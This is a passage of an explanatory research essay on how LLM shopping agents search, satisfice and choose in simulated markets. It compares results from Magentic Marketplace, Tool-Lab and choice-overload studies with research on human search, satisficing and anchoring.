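The fall from 89% to 29% in Tool-Lab may be less serious than it looks, because a careful human shopper might have done the same. Comparing two coffees on dollars, cents and weight takes six requests, which would cost $60, and few people would spend that much to choose a bag of coffee.

The reservation-price rule gives the same answer. In the earlier market with prices from $10 to $20, another quote is never worth more than $5, so a buyer who pays $10 per quote should take the first offer. If the principal really had to pay the charge, an agent that skipped the inspections and bought a slightly more expensive coffee would have saved money overall. That purchase would still count as a miss under Tool-Lab's success measure, which is based only on the unit price.

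The rule fits less well with the models' choice of which facts to skip. For a single bag, the cents can change the price by at most 99 cents, so paying $10 to learn them never makes sense, but the weight can double or halve the unit price. An agent that has paid for the dollar price but not the weight can't properly use the price unless it has reason to think the bags are about the same size. An agent buying one bag should have bought neither fact, but one buying 40 bags for an office should have bought both, because a saving of $3 a bag comes to $120.

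The effect of the wording is also hard to explain as careful weighing of costs. Naming the goal as the lowest price per weight did not lower the price of the coffee or the requests, yet it raised the success rate under the charge from 29% to 83%. Perhaps the models treated the specific goal as an order to carry out no matter how much the requests cost. They may also have failed to see, when the goal was vague, that the weight was worth paying to learn. The principal would want different remedies for these two problems, since the first could lead a model to spend $60 to save $3.

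The results are easier to judge when requests are free, because a buyer should then keep looking as long as anything it hasn't seen could change its choice. The models still missed the lowest unit price in 11% of sessions with the vague goal and 6% with the specific one. Some of the misses with the vague goal may have been reasonable, since that goal can leave room to prefer a better coffee at a higher price. The misses with the specific goal are harder to justify, although a model could have requested every fact and then miscalculated the unit price.

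Buyer agents may someday face real charges for information. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a market in which they make very small payments to sellers and reviewers for verified product data. An agent would then need a policy for which fact to buy next and when to stop. The paper treats this as the central open problem, and recommends that the agent consult its owner when the cost of further investigation approaches the value at stake. With a $10 charge and a $15 bag of coffee, the agent would reach that point at about the first request. A one-cent charge would not justify failing to request the bag's weight.

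### Tests that leave nothing to search for

Several well-known experiments on shopping agents can't measure search, because their designs remove the need for it. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models using ABxLab, the software behind *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. ABxLab intercepts a web page before the agent sees it and changes a price, a rating or a marketing message. According to Li and colleagues, the agent chooses between two products, each with its own page. It can't open a third product page, so the results don't show how many it would open in a larger store.

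ACES, another mock store for testing shopping agents, shows the whole assortment at once, and Kireyev's hotel test also shows the model every option. This lets researchers attribute the agent's choice to the price, rating or position they changed, without wondering whether it found the alternatives. But an agent that does well on such a test may still, on a real site, buy before it reaches the product it would have preferred.

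The problem may not show up in small stores, even when agents are free to browse. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort in a version of their general store with about 70 products per task. With all the steering devices switched on, it still bought the best product in 90% of runs. In the store with 2,112 products, it never bought the best product under the same kinds of steering.

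## Why do buyer agents choose worse when there are more options?

When Bansal and colleagues lengthened the search results in Magentic Marketplace from 3 businesses to 100, every model they tested as a buyer agent did worse for its customers. This departs from standard economic theory, in which extra options can't leave a buyer worse off because the buyer can ignore them. The agents may have done worse partly because the longer lists consisted almost entirely of unsuitable businesses. But tests outside shopping suggest that language models also get worse at picking the right option as the number of options grows, even when the right one is always on the list.

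### From three search results to a hundred

In the larger restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers varied how many search results each agent received. They scored each model by total consumer welfare, the sum of the customers' surpluses. An agent that always found the cheapest suitable restaurant would have scored about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall | Messages per customer |
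|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% | 10 to 15 throughout |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | rose to about 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% | rose from 5 to over 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% | 5 to 10 throughout |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% | 5 to 10 throughout |

The welfare totals are rounded, so they don't exactly match the percentages. For GPT-5 with 100 results, Bansal and colleagues give 1,400 in the text of their blog post but about 1,100 in the chart description. Only the lower figure fits the 44% fall in their paper.

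GPT-4o scored lowest of the five models with three results and second highest with a hundred, so a test with short lists would have been a poor guide to which model to use with long ones.

GPT-5 can do well with more than three results. In another experiment in the same market, with ten search results per page, the model came close to the best possible total. Nobody appears to have repeated the 3-to-100 experiment with a model from 2026.

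### The researchers' explanation

Bansal and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the cause, which they did not test separately. It has four steps:

1. A longer list leads the agent to write to more businesses, many of which can't supply what the customer wants.
2. These conversations fill up the agent's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time.
3. The more unsuitable businesses the agent has written to, the likelier it is that one of them makes an early offer.
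4. The agent tends to accept early offers, as it did in the arrival-order test, so it buys from an unsuitable business.

Arithmetic supports the third step. Suppose three businesses suit the customer, and every business the agent writes to is equally likely to make the first offer. If the agent writes only to those three, the first offer always comes from a suitable business. If it writes to ten businesses, including those three, the chance that the first offer comes from a suitable one is 30%. If it writes to a hundred, the chance is 3%.

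On this account, Gemini 2.5 Flash should have lost the most welfare, because it wrote to every business on the list. An agent that paid for the first of a hundred offers regardless of fit would have bought something unsuitable about 97% of the time, and its customers would have lost money overall. But Gemini kept about four-fifths of its welfare. Either it turned down most of the unsuitable offers, or unsuitable restaurants seldom made any, since a restaurant that doesn't serve flautas can't easily offer them.

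Sonnet 4 fits the hypothesis less well. It sent 10 to 15 messages per customer however long the list was, yet its welfare fell the most, so an increase in messages can't be the cause. Bansal and colleagues report in their blog post that it often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. A longer list seems to have made this model worse at guessing which businesses to contact.

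Sonnet 4 may also have changed how it spread its messages across restaurants, which the message count would not show. Twelve messages could be four to each of three restaurants or one to each of twelve, and in the second case the agent would have learned less about each restaurant.

In a later talk, Bansal and colleagues said that welfare dropped because the agents contacted too few businesses. Their paper gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the problem starts with too many conversations. The talk's explanation also doesn't fit GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which sent the fewest messages and lost the least welfare. The results for the five models make more sense if welfare depends on which businesses an agent contacts, since a few messages to the right ones are enough.

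### A longer list or a worse one?

Lengthening the list in the experiment also reduced the share of suitable businesses on it. Each customer has only about three suitable sellers, so a list of three can consist entirely of them, while a list of a hundred must include about 97 unsuitable businesses.

The added businesses are also likely to be the worst matches. According to Microsoft's documentation, the marketplace ranks its search results, so going from 3 results to 100 adds the restaurants ranked 4th to 100th.

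GPT-5 scored about 2,000 of a possible 2,200 with three results, so the top three must already have included a good choice for most customers. The other 97 restaurants could have added about 200 at most. If the same three restaurants headed the longer list, an agent that stopped reading after the third would have done just as well as it did with three results.

The study's other comparison has the same complication, because it changed the quality of the options as well as their number. Agents did better when the researchers gave them the three best matches than when they had to work through pages of ten search results, and the small open-weight models had particular trouble with the search results.

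To separate the two effects, researchers could add restaurants that meet all of the customer's requirements but charge slightly more, so that the list grows while every option on it remains acceptable. A careless choice would then cost the customer a dollar or two, instead of the full price of a meal that doesn't meet the requirements. Welfare would probably fall much less, even if the agent picked the best restaurant just as rarely.

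Still, the agents' losses were real mistakes, because the longer list included every option from the shorter one. Search results on real sites are often padded with poor matches too, so a buyer agent needs to be able to ignore them. Newer models can sometimes handle a very large selection. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in Li and colleagues' neutral store, although there it could sort and filter the products instead of comparing them all.

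### One right answer among 160

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of options more cleanly, using a task other than shopping. They gave language models a question and a numbered list of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 candidate answers, exactly one of which was correct. The models could see every candidate from the start, so they did not have to search, wait for replies or ask for more information.

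The tasks included finding the passage that helps answer a question, choosing a diagnosis based on medical records, and assigning categories in an Amazon dataset. In every task, accuracy fell as the list grew. The table gives results for the diagnosis task and for a 1,000-question run of the passage task.

| Model | Task | Correct with 5 candidates | Correct with 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
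| Phi-4-mini | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Diagnoses | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

Some decline is expected, since a model that guesses will be right 20% of the time with 5 candidates and less than 1% with 160. But a model that reliably recognized the correct answer would pick it from either list.

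Most of the models in the study are small open-weight ones, much weaker than those that power commercial shopping agents. GPT-5.4 is the exception, and Lin and colleagues report its results only for diagnoses. Its accuracy also fell as the list grew, to 68% with 320 candidates and 49% with 640, but it remained far more accurate than the three open-weight models, none of which got more than about 9% right with 640.

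The decline also depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-30B lost only 8 percentage points on passages as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates, so no single list length marks where a model begins to fail. Choosing a restaurant from short descriptions might be easier than choosing a diagnosis, or harder if the descriptions leave out what the customer needs to know.

### The correct answer loses its lead

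Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities that a model gives to the different answers. They scored each candidate by the logarithm of the probability that the model would give it as the answer, then calculated what they call the gold margin:

gold margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(most likely wrong answer)

As the list of candidates grew, the correct answer's margin over the most likely wrong answer shrank and sometimes became negative, meaning the wrong answer was more likely. For one model, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.88 with 5 candidates to 0.44 with 160, while that of the most likely wrong answer rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

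A fall in the probability of the correct answer would not be worrying on its own. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a weight of 80 and each of four wrong answers a weight of 5. The weights total 100, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.80. If 155 more wrong answers are added, each with a weight of 5, the total rises to 875 and the probability of the correct answer drops to about 0.09. But the correct answer is still 16 times as likely as any other, so the model ranks it first.

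This dilution doesn't change the gold margin, which depends only on the ratio of the correct answer's probability to its closest rival's. In Lin and colleagues' example, that ratio fell from 8:1 to 2:1, so the longer list had both added rivals and made the correct answer harder to tell from the closest one.

Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the correct answer, because its score dropped sharply while the best wrong answer's score stayed fairly steady. The scores alone aren't enough to establish that, because probabilities must add up to a fixed total, and the correct answer's score can fall simply because the other candidates are more numerous or more plausible. A list of 160 is also more likely than a list of 5 to include a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one, such as a charger that meets every one of a shopper's requirements except the voltage.

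### Early candidates are hard to displace

As the list grew, the models also favoured candidates near the top more strongly. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, three open-weight models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly across the whole list. The preference remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the candidates in reverse, so it was not simply a preference for low numbers.

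In a further test, Lin and colleagues found the wrong answer that a model rated highest, then inserted the correct answer at different places in the list. The later the correct answer came, the more often the model stuck with the wrong one. Some of the stronger models did slightly better again when the correct answer came last.

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose mostly early candidates, but apparently not because they gave too little attention to later ones. Lin and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a model's internal calculations give to each part of the text. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to later candidates. The cause of the preference is still unclear.

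Lin and colleagues' models had the full list before they answered, so the closest parallel in shopping is an agent that reads a hundred restaurant descriptions and decides which ones to contact, rather than one that accepts the first offer. Bansal and colleagues' test of list position used only three businesses, so it would probably have missed such a bias, which grows with the length of the list.

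However, a preference for the top of the list can't by itself explain why welfare fell in Magentic Marketplace. This preference does harm when the correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, as in Lin and colleagues' tests. But ranked search results should put the best matches near the top, so the same preference would protect an agent from the poor options further down. Sonnet 4 would have done better with a hundred results if it had chosen only from the first three.

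### Is long text the problem?

A list of 160 candidates is also a long text, and language models often make more mistakes with long inputs. Bansal and colleagues name limited understanding of long contexts as a possible cause of their result.

Lin and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of candidates fixed and padding the prompt with copies of a short, irrelevant passage, up to 7,520 tokens in total. On the passage task, average accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 0.4 for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis task, it fell by 3.6, 6.5 and 2.5 points, respectively. Longer text therefore reduced accuracy somewhat on the medical task, but far less than longer lists, which had reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 76 points.

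The padding was shorter than the lists it was meant to imitate, since 160 diagnoses take up about 18,600 tokens. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a second check, which gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong diagnoses with longer descriptions. This raised the average prompt with 160 candidates from about 13,100 to 20,100 tokens, but the extra length did not consistently lower accuracy the way extra candidates did.

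These results count against the idea that context length alone makes agents choose worse. They are less informative about the second step in Bansal and colleagues' hypothesis, because irrelevant filler is easy to ignore. A buyer agent's context fills up with conversations that look relevant, such as one with a restaurant that has live music and outdoor seating but no flautas. The agent could later confuse two such restaurants, and the padding test was not designed to detect that kind of error.

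Asking the models to reason step by step or criticize their first answer sometimes raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the list grew. Lin and colleagues had more success when they broke up or reshuffled the list.

### Choice overload in people

Bansal and colleagues call their result a "paradox of choice", a phrase from research on human shoppers. In the best-known study in that field, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered grocery shoppers a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

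Iyengar and Lepper found something similar with chocolates. People who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs 6.3. As payment for taking part, 48% of the small-choice group took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 12% of the large-choice group.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these effects. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is indistinguishable from zero. One of the studies repeated the jam experiment with about 500 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload.

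That average combines experiments that found strong overload with others in which people benefited from more options, especially when they had expertise or clear preferences. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that published articles were more likely than unpublished manuscripts to report overload, which suggests that journals favoured the surprising result.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult decision task, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to spend little effort. After accounting for these conditions, it found a statistically significant overall effect.

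The two analyses may be compatible, because we would expect an average effect near zero if extra options hurt people in some situations and helped them in others. The question is still not settled, though. Zhang and Xu, who set out to resolve the conflicting findings, note that many people consider them inconsistent even across meta-analyses, and field evidence for overload continues to appear. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a large experiment in which interested visitors were most likely to buy when shown two items.

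### Walking away and choosing badly

The human research suggests that Alice's agent is unlikely to suffer from choice overload. Its preferences are clear, since Alice wants a particular dish, two amenities and the lowest price. There is also usually a single best restaurant for her, and Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that a choice is easy when one option is obviously better than the rest, however many there are. Someone with a complete table of menus, amenities and prices could easily find her restaurant among a hundred. But the agent has to build that table by asking, so its difficulty lies at least partly in deciding whom to ask. People choosing among 24 jams didn't have this problem because they could see all the jams in front of them.

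The human studies also usually measure whether people choose anything or how satisfied they are afterward, rather than how good their choice was, because there is no objectively correct choice for a product like jam. The nearest human equivalent to the agents' failure comes from older work on decision quality. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) credits Jacoby and colleagues (1974) with the idea that decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse.

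Later researchers separated the number of options from the number of facts about each one. More facts can improve a decision, but more options can make it worse if they involve difficult trade-offs. In Magentic Marketplace, buyer agents' choices only got worse with more options. This is not surprising, since GPT-5 already came close to the best possible score with three results and so had little room to improve.

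A person overloaded with options may buy nothing. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, using a version of Weitzman's closed-box model in which the searcher tries to limit regret. Each additional option might be the best one, so it creates another way to choose wrongly. As the menu grows, the searcher becomes more likely to opt out.

Opting out would often have been better for the agents too, since the customer would have lost nothing. But an agent asked to place an order has little reason to return without placing one. Lin and colleagues' models could not opt out, since their task was to select one candidate.

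Bansal and colleagues say that agents make worse selections from longer lists, which would make their response quite different from that of the jam shoppers. The welfare totals leave this uncertain because they would also fall if agents gave up. If two-thirds of Sonnet 4's customers had bought nothing and the rest had bought as well as before, its total would have fallen by about as much as the 65% observed. A count of completed purchases at each list length would show how many agents bought badly and how many did not buy.

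## Do buyer agents satisfice as people do?

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents in their market were "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". If so, each agent had some standard and would have rejected any offer below it. Experiments show that many people search roughly this way. Nobody knows whether buyer agents do, because no published test appears to have worsened the first offer, or raised the standard, and recorded whether the agent keeps looking.

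### Simon's house seller

Herbert Simon thought that economists credited people with more knowledge and computing power than they have. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed a simpler procedure, which he named satisficing in a sequel a year later. His example is a person selling a house who considers any price over $15,000 satisfactory. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller accepts the first one above that price, which Simon calls an aspiration level.

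Simon argues that the seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will ever come. This is his reply to the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory.

The aspiration level also moves. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A searcher who finds nothing satisfactory can also look at more options, and Simon thought that persistent searchers would do more of this and less lowering of the standard. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, turns the account into five parts that a program can follow:

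1. Examine options one at a time.
2. Compare each with the aspiration level.
3. Stop at the first that passes.
4. Raise or lower the level according to how hard the search is proving.
5. Raise or lower the maximum number of options to examine in the same way.

Without the fourth part, a searcher can get stuck. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning program that scores each action by how far its results exceed or fall short of a set level. When the level is out of reach, the program never settles on an action.

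A searcher can also have several standards at once. Alice's agent might have separate standards for the dish, each amenity and the price, and could be strict about the live music while accepting any price.

### An aspiration level and a reservation price

In an appendix, Simon works backward from the last day to find the best acceptance level for a seller who knows how likely each offer is. Each day, the seller should accept any offer above the price they can expect to get by refusing and continuing to choose well.

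The same method works for a buyer. In the earlier market, all prices from $10 to $20 are equally likely. Suppose that three offers will arrive, waiting costs nothing, and each offer lapses when the next one comes. The buyer has to accept the third offer if it gets that far, and that offer will be $15 on average, so it should accept the second if it is $15 or less. A buyer who rejects the first offer can therefore expect to pay $13.75, and should accept the first only if it is $13.75 or less, which happens 37.5% of the time. If the offers don't lapse, the buyer should wait for all three and can expect to pay $12.50.

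A reservation price is therefore a calculated aspiration level. Simon doubted that real sellers could make this calculation, since it takes nearly complete information about future offers. He expected them to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in, until they received one they would accept. A buyer would start with a low price and raise it.

Whether such a rough standard is sensible depends on what the searcher can know. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and found two separate traditions. In one, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and satisficing usually does worse than calculating the best choice. In the other, nobody can list everything that might happen, or the problem is too large to compute, and satisficing can do better than more complicated methods.

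Buying flautas in a simulated market is closer to the first case. The agent doesn't know the spread of prices, but there are only a few possible outcomes. It could estimate the spread from a handful of quotes and do the arithmetic immediately. A rough standard is easier to defend in a real market, where a contractor may discover rot behind the wall or go out of business halfway through the job.

### What people turn down

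Purchases alone can't show that someone has a standard, because they don't record what the person saw and refused. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), addressed this problem with an experiment on 76 students. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so students had to calculate its value. They could change their selection at any time for up to two minutes. The computer paid them the value of whichever option they had selected at a random moment, which gave them a reason to select the best option they had found so far.

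Of the 76 students, 68 switched from lower to higher amounts far more consistently than they would have by clicking at random, as people do when they evaluate options one by one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which these 68 stopped looking.

| Options on screen | Stopping level, 3 operations per option | Stopping level, 7 operations per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
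| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

Students kept searching below these levels and stopped above them in about 86% of observations with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones. Stopping at random would give 50%. Students who found a large amount early also stopped early, so a self-imposed time limit doesn't explain the results.

The students' stopping levels were not optimal. In Caplin and colleagues' model of optimal search, the stopping level depends on the effort each option takes, which fits the students' lower levels for harder sums. It should not depend on the number of options, but the students' levels rose steeply as that number increased.

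The distribution of amounts suggests a reason. The average was about $4, about one option in eleven was worth more than $9.54, and one in fifty was worth more than $15.54. With the simpler sums, students therefore stopped at a level that they could expect about one option on the screen to reach, whether there were 10, 20 or 40. They had seen a graph of the distribution, and seem to have aimed higher when a longer list made a very good option more likely.

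Even so, they failed to choose the best option 11% of the time when they had ten simple options and 81% of the time when they had forty hard ones.

### What people do with prices

*Evaluating Search Cost Models* (Düll, Karle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to ordinary shopping. Online workers had to buy an imaginary product from one of up to 100 shops. To see a shop's price, they had to type in a 16-digit code, which took about a minute. In the main version, prices ran from $3 to $6, and participants kept the difference between $6 and the price they paid. They could return to any earlier shop.

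The median number of shops searched ranged from 2 to 10 across versions of the experiment. People searched more when most prices were high, even if they knew nothing about the spread of prices. Among these uninformed participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the median was 8 shops when high prices were common and 5 when low prices were common. They must have been responding to the prices they found, as someone with a standard for an acceptable price would.

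Other results fit a fixed standard less well. Dean (2017) sets out two predictions of Simon's theory in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. A searcher who stops before looking at everything should choose the last item examined, and the value of the best item so far should predict whether the search continues. In every version of Düll and colleagues' experiment, at least 29.7% of participants went back to an earlier shop without having searched them all. The last price participants had seen affected their decision to continue in only six of ten versions.

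A falling aspiration level could explain the returns. A shopper might refuse $4.20, find only $5.10 and $5.60 at the next two shops, and then go back because $4.20 now seems good enough.

In one version, Düll and colleagues multiplied all prices by five, so the possible savings were five times as large for the same typing. If a participant's time was worth 20 cents a minute, about what they reported earning, then by the reservation-price rule they should have searched 2.7 shops on average in the ordinary version and 6.1 in the expensive one. But the median was 2 in both, and the averages were 10.5 and 10.6. Carefully weighing dollars against minutes would have led to more searching in the expensive version, so people seem to have judged prices relative to the range on offer. A standard such as "in the cheapest third" would produce about the same amount of searching in both versions.

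Evidence that human shoppers satisfice is mixed. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012) studied online book buyers' browsing records. According to Düll and colleagues, the study found that shoppers returned to shops they had already visited, and that high prices did not make them significantly more likely to keep looking. This looks more like Stigler's shopper, who decides in advance how many quotes to get. But Bronnenberg and colleagues found that people tended to discover the product they bought late in their search, as Simon's theory predicts. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

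People also stop early in the secretary problem. Candidates appear in random order, the chooser can't go back to one already rejected, and only choosing the best counts as a success. With many candidates, the best policy is to let about 37% go by and then take the first who beats them all. In experiments published in 1997, Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport found that participants tended to stop sooner than this policy would.

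Stopping early is therefore not peculiar to machines. But people's stopping usually depends to some extent on what they have found.

### Why first-offer rates don't settle it

Bansal and colleagues infer satisficing from how rarely their agents chose the second or third offer, but almost any rate of first-offer acceptance is consistent with some standard for a good enough offer.

The agents knew the average price of what they were buying, which would be a natural aspiration level. In the $10 to $20 market, an agent that accepted any price up to the $15 average would take the first offer half the time. An agent that accepted any price up to $20 would always take the first offer, so its purchases would look the same as those of an agent with no price standard.

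GPT-4.1's choices of contractors could come from satisficing, but also from irregular message checking. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A satisficer would produce similar shares (60%, 24% and 16% for the first, second and third offers) if each offer had a 60% chance of meeting its standard and it took the third whenever the first two failed. An agent that ignored prices and checked its messages at irregular intervals could produce the same figures, because it would sometimes find several offers waiting.

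If all three offers were identical, they would all meet a fixed standard or all fail it, so an agent that refused the first would have no reason to accept the second. A falling standard, or some other reason, would then have to explain GPT-4.1's later choices.

There is better evidence that buyer agents apply a standard of fit. The strongest models beat a random choice among fully suitable businesses, so they must have avoided most businesses that lacked an amenity, either by refusing their offers or by never asking for one. The hasty purchases in Li and colleagues' mock stores also tended to meet the stated requirements. So buyer agents may satisfice on fit while paying little attention to price, which would still go against their instruction to find the lowest price.

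### Telling a standard from a habit

Two changes to the arrival-order test would help most. One is to randomize the first offer's price, say between $11 and $19, while keeping reply times and later offers the same. The other is to keep all the offers the same and vary the standard for an acceptable offer.

The table shows what three kinds of agent would do. The third kind searches for a fixed time and then buys the cheapest suitable offer it has found.

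| Change | Satisficer | Agent that takes whatever comes first | Agent that searches for a fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer costs $19 instead of $11 | Refuses it more often | Pays as before | Chooses it less often, after the same search |
| Price standard becomes stricter | Searches longer | Searches as before | Searches as before |
| First offer passes, but a cheaper one is coming | Pays | Pays | Buys the cheaper one if it arrives in time |

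The second change needs care because an agent told to "pay no more than $12" may refuse $14 only because it is following instructions. To test whether the agent forms its own standard, researchers could keep the instructions fixed and vary the average price they give it. If it does, an agent told that flautas usually cost $11 should be less willing to accept the same offer than one told they usually cost $16.

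No published study of buyer agents appears to have made either change. In the closest study, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight actions to answer a question with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything relevant. After each result, they asked the model, in a side conversation it would not see again, whether the result was useful.

The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted, though it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer.

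To find out what made agents stop, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared two groups of cases at the same step. In the first, every result so far had been useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that responds to a run of bad results should stop more often in the first group, while one that stops after a set number of steps should stop equally often in both. All four open-weight models tested without added guidance stopped less often in the first group. When the researchers told the smaller models how many actions they had and then doubled that number, the models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence without any prompting.

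These agents searched too long, so LLM agents have no general tendency to stop early. The study also shows that a model can judge a result correctly and then not act on it. Asking a buyer agent whether $19 is a good price would therefore not reveal whether it would refuse to pay that much.

Researchers could make the same comparison in a market, using agents that have each checked their messages twice and hold one suitable offer. Some would be offered $11 and others $19. If both groups pay equally often, price plays no part in the decision to stop.

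### Settling early without a standard

An agent might also commit to an option because it made a good first impression, without considering whether it was good enough. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, where an LLM agent chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents should answer an arithmetic question. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the choosing agent saw each one's record so far.

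Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and then use it almost exclusively. In many runs, they settled on the worse agent. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to less-tested options mostly chose the better agent while still trying the other.

This can happen if the chooser follows a very simple rule: it tries each agent once, then always picks the one with the better average. If A succeeds and B fails, B's average is zero and A's stays above zero, so the chooser never tries B again. With these success rates, the chooser would end up always picking the worse agent in at least one run in five.

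The models' mistake was to stop checking too soon, though it had a fairly small effect in this test. Always using the worse agent would lose about 5 correct answers in 50. The difference between the agents was also hard to detect, because if each answered 25 questions, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time.

The result does not rule out satisficing either, because an agent that accepts a 50% success rate would also stay with its partner. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether the agent leaves a partner that fails nearly every time.

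Choi and colleagues' task is also just loosely similar to shopping, because their agent learned how good a choice was only after making it, while a buyer agent can read an offer before paying. Early commitment therefore better explains why buyer agents write to only a few sellers than why they accept a bad price they can see.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two bandit tasks, in which a player learns what each option pays by trying it. In one, 45 people had played 20 games of ten rounds with two options whose average payoffs stayed the same. In the other, 31 people had played 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs drifted. The researchers gave the same tasks to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

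People explore partly at random and partly by deliberately trying the options they know least about. In the stable task, models that reasoned did about as much of both as people. In the drifting task, these models were less effective than people at choosing which uncertain options to check, and people's choices lost them the least overall. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

LLMs can also do better than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all five models tested scored higher than human participants on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by trial which of four decks of cards pay off. Several models preferred one of the two good decks, while people split their choices about evenly between them. The task is famous in psychology, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of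 it.

These tasks involve repeated choices. Simon's moving aspiration level also requires them, because a buyer that never sees how earlier searches turned out has less information for adjusting its aspirations. Bansal and colleagues note that their markets were static, so agents could not learn from past requests and outcomes. If Alice's agent ordered dinner every week and remembered what it paid, researchers could test whether a run of cheap meals makes it more selective.

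## Does the first price anchor the deal, as it does for people?

A seller's first price seems to affect what an LLM buyer pays. But the most direct test used three Gemini models that are now more than two years old, and one of them responded much less than the other two. The effect is better established in people, although publication bias may account for part of it. Tests of 2026 models provide more evidence about how well agents bargain than about how the other side's first price affects them.

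Anchoring is easy to confuse with first-offer acceptance, but an agent can be anchored by a first offer without accepting it. Suppose a contractor quotes $2,000 for a fence, and a buyer agent haggles for eight rounds and pays $1,800. If the contractor had started at $1,600, the agent would have haggled just as long and paid $1,500. The change in the opening quote alone would have lowered the final price by $300.

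An agent that pays the $2,000 at once shows no anchoring, although Bansal and colleagues also use that word for their arrival-order result. To test for anchoring, they would have had to vary the first price and see whether the agents' later bids moved with it.

One way to compare experiments is by how many cents the final price rises for each extra dollar on the opening price. For the haggling agent, it rises 75 cents. An agent that always pays the opening price would score a full dollar, the highest score, without being anchored, so the measure is useful only when the buyer bargains.

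### What a first number does to people

Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe the classic demonstration of anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. People who saw the 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw the 65 estimated 45%.

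The wheel may be unusual. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high anchors raised people's answers by 0.825 standard deviations compared with low ones, a large effect. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive.

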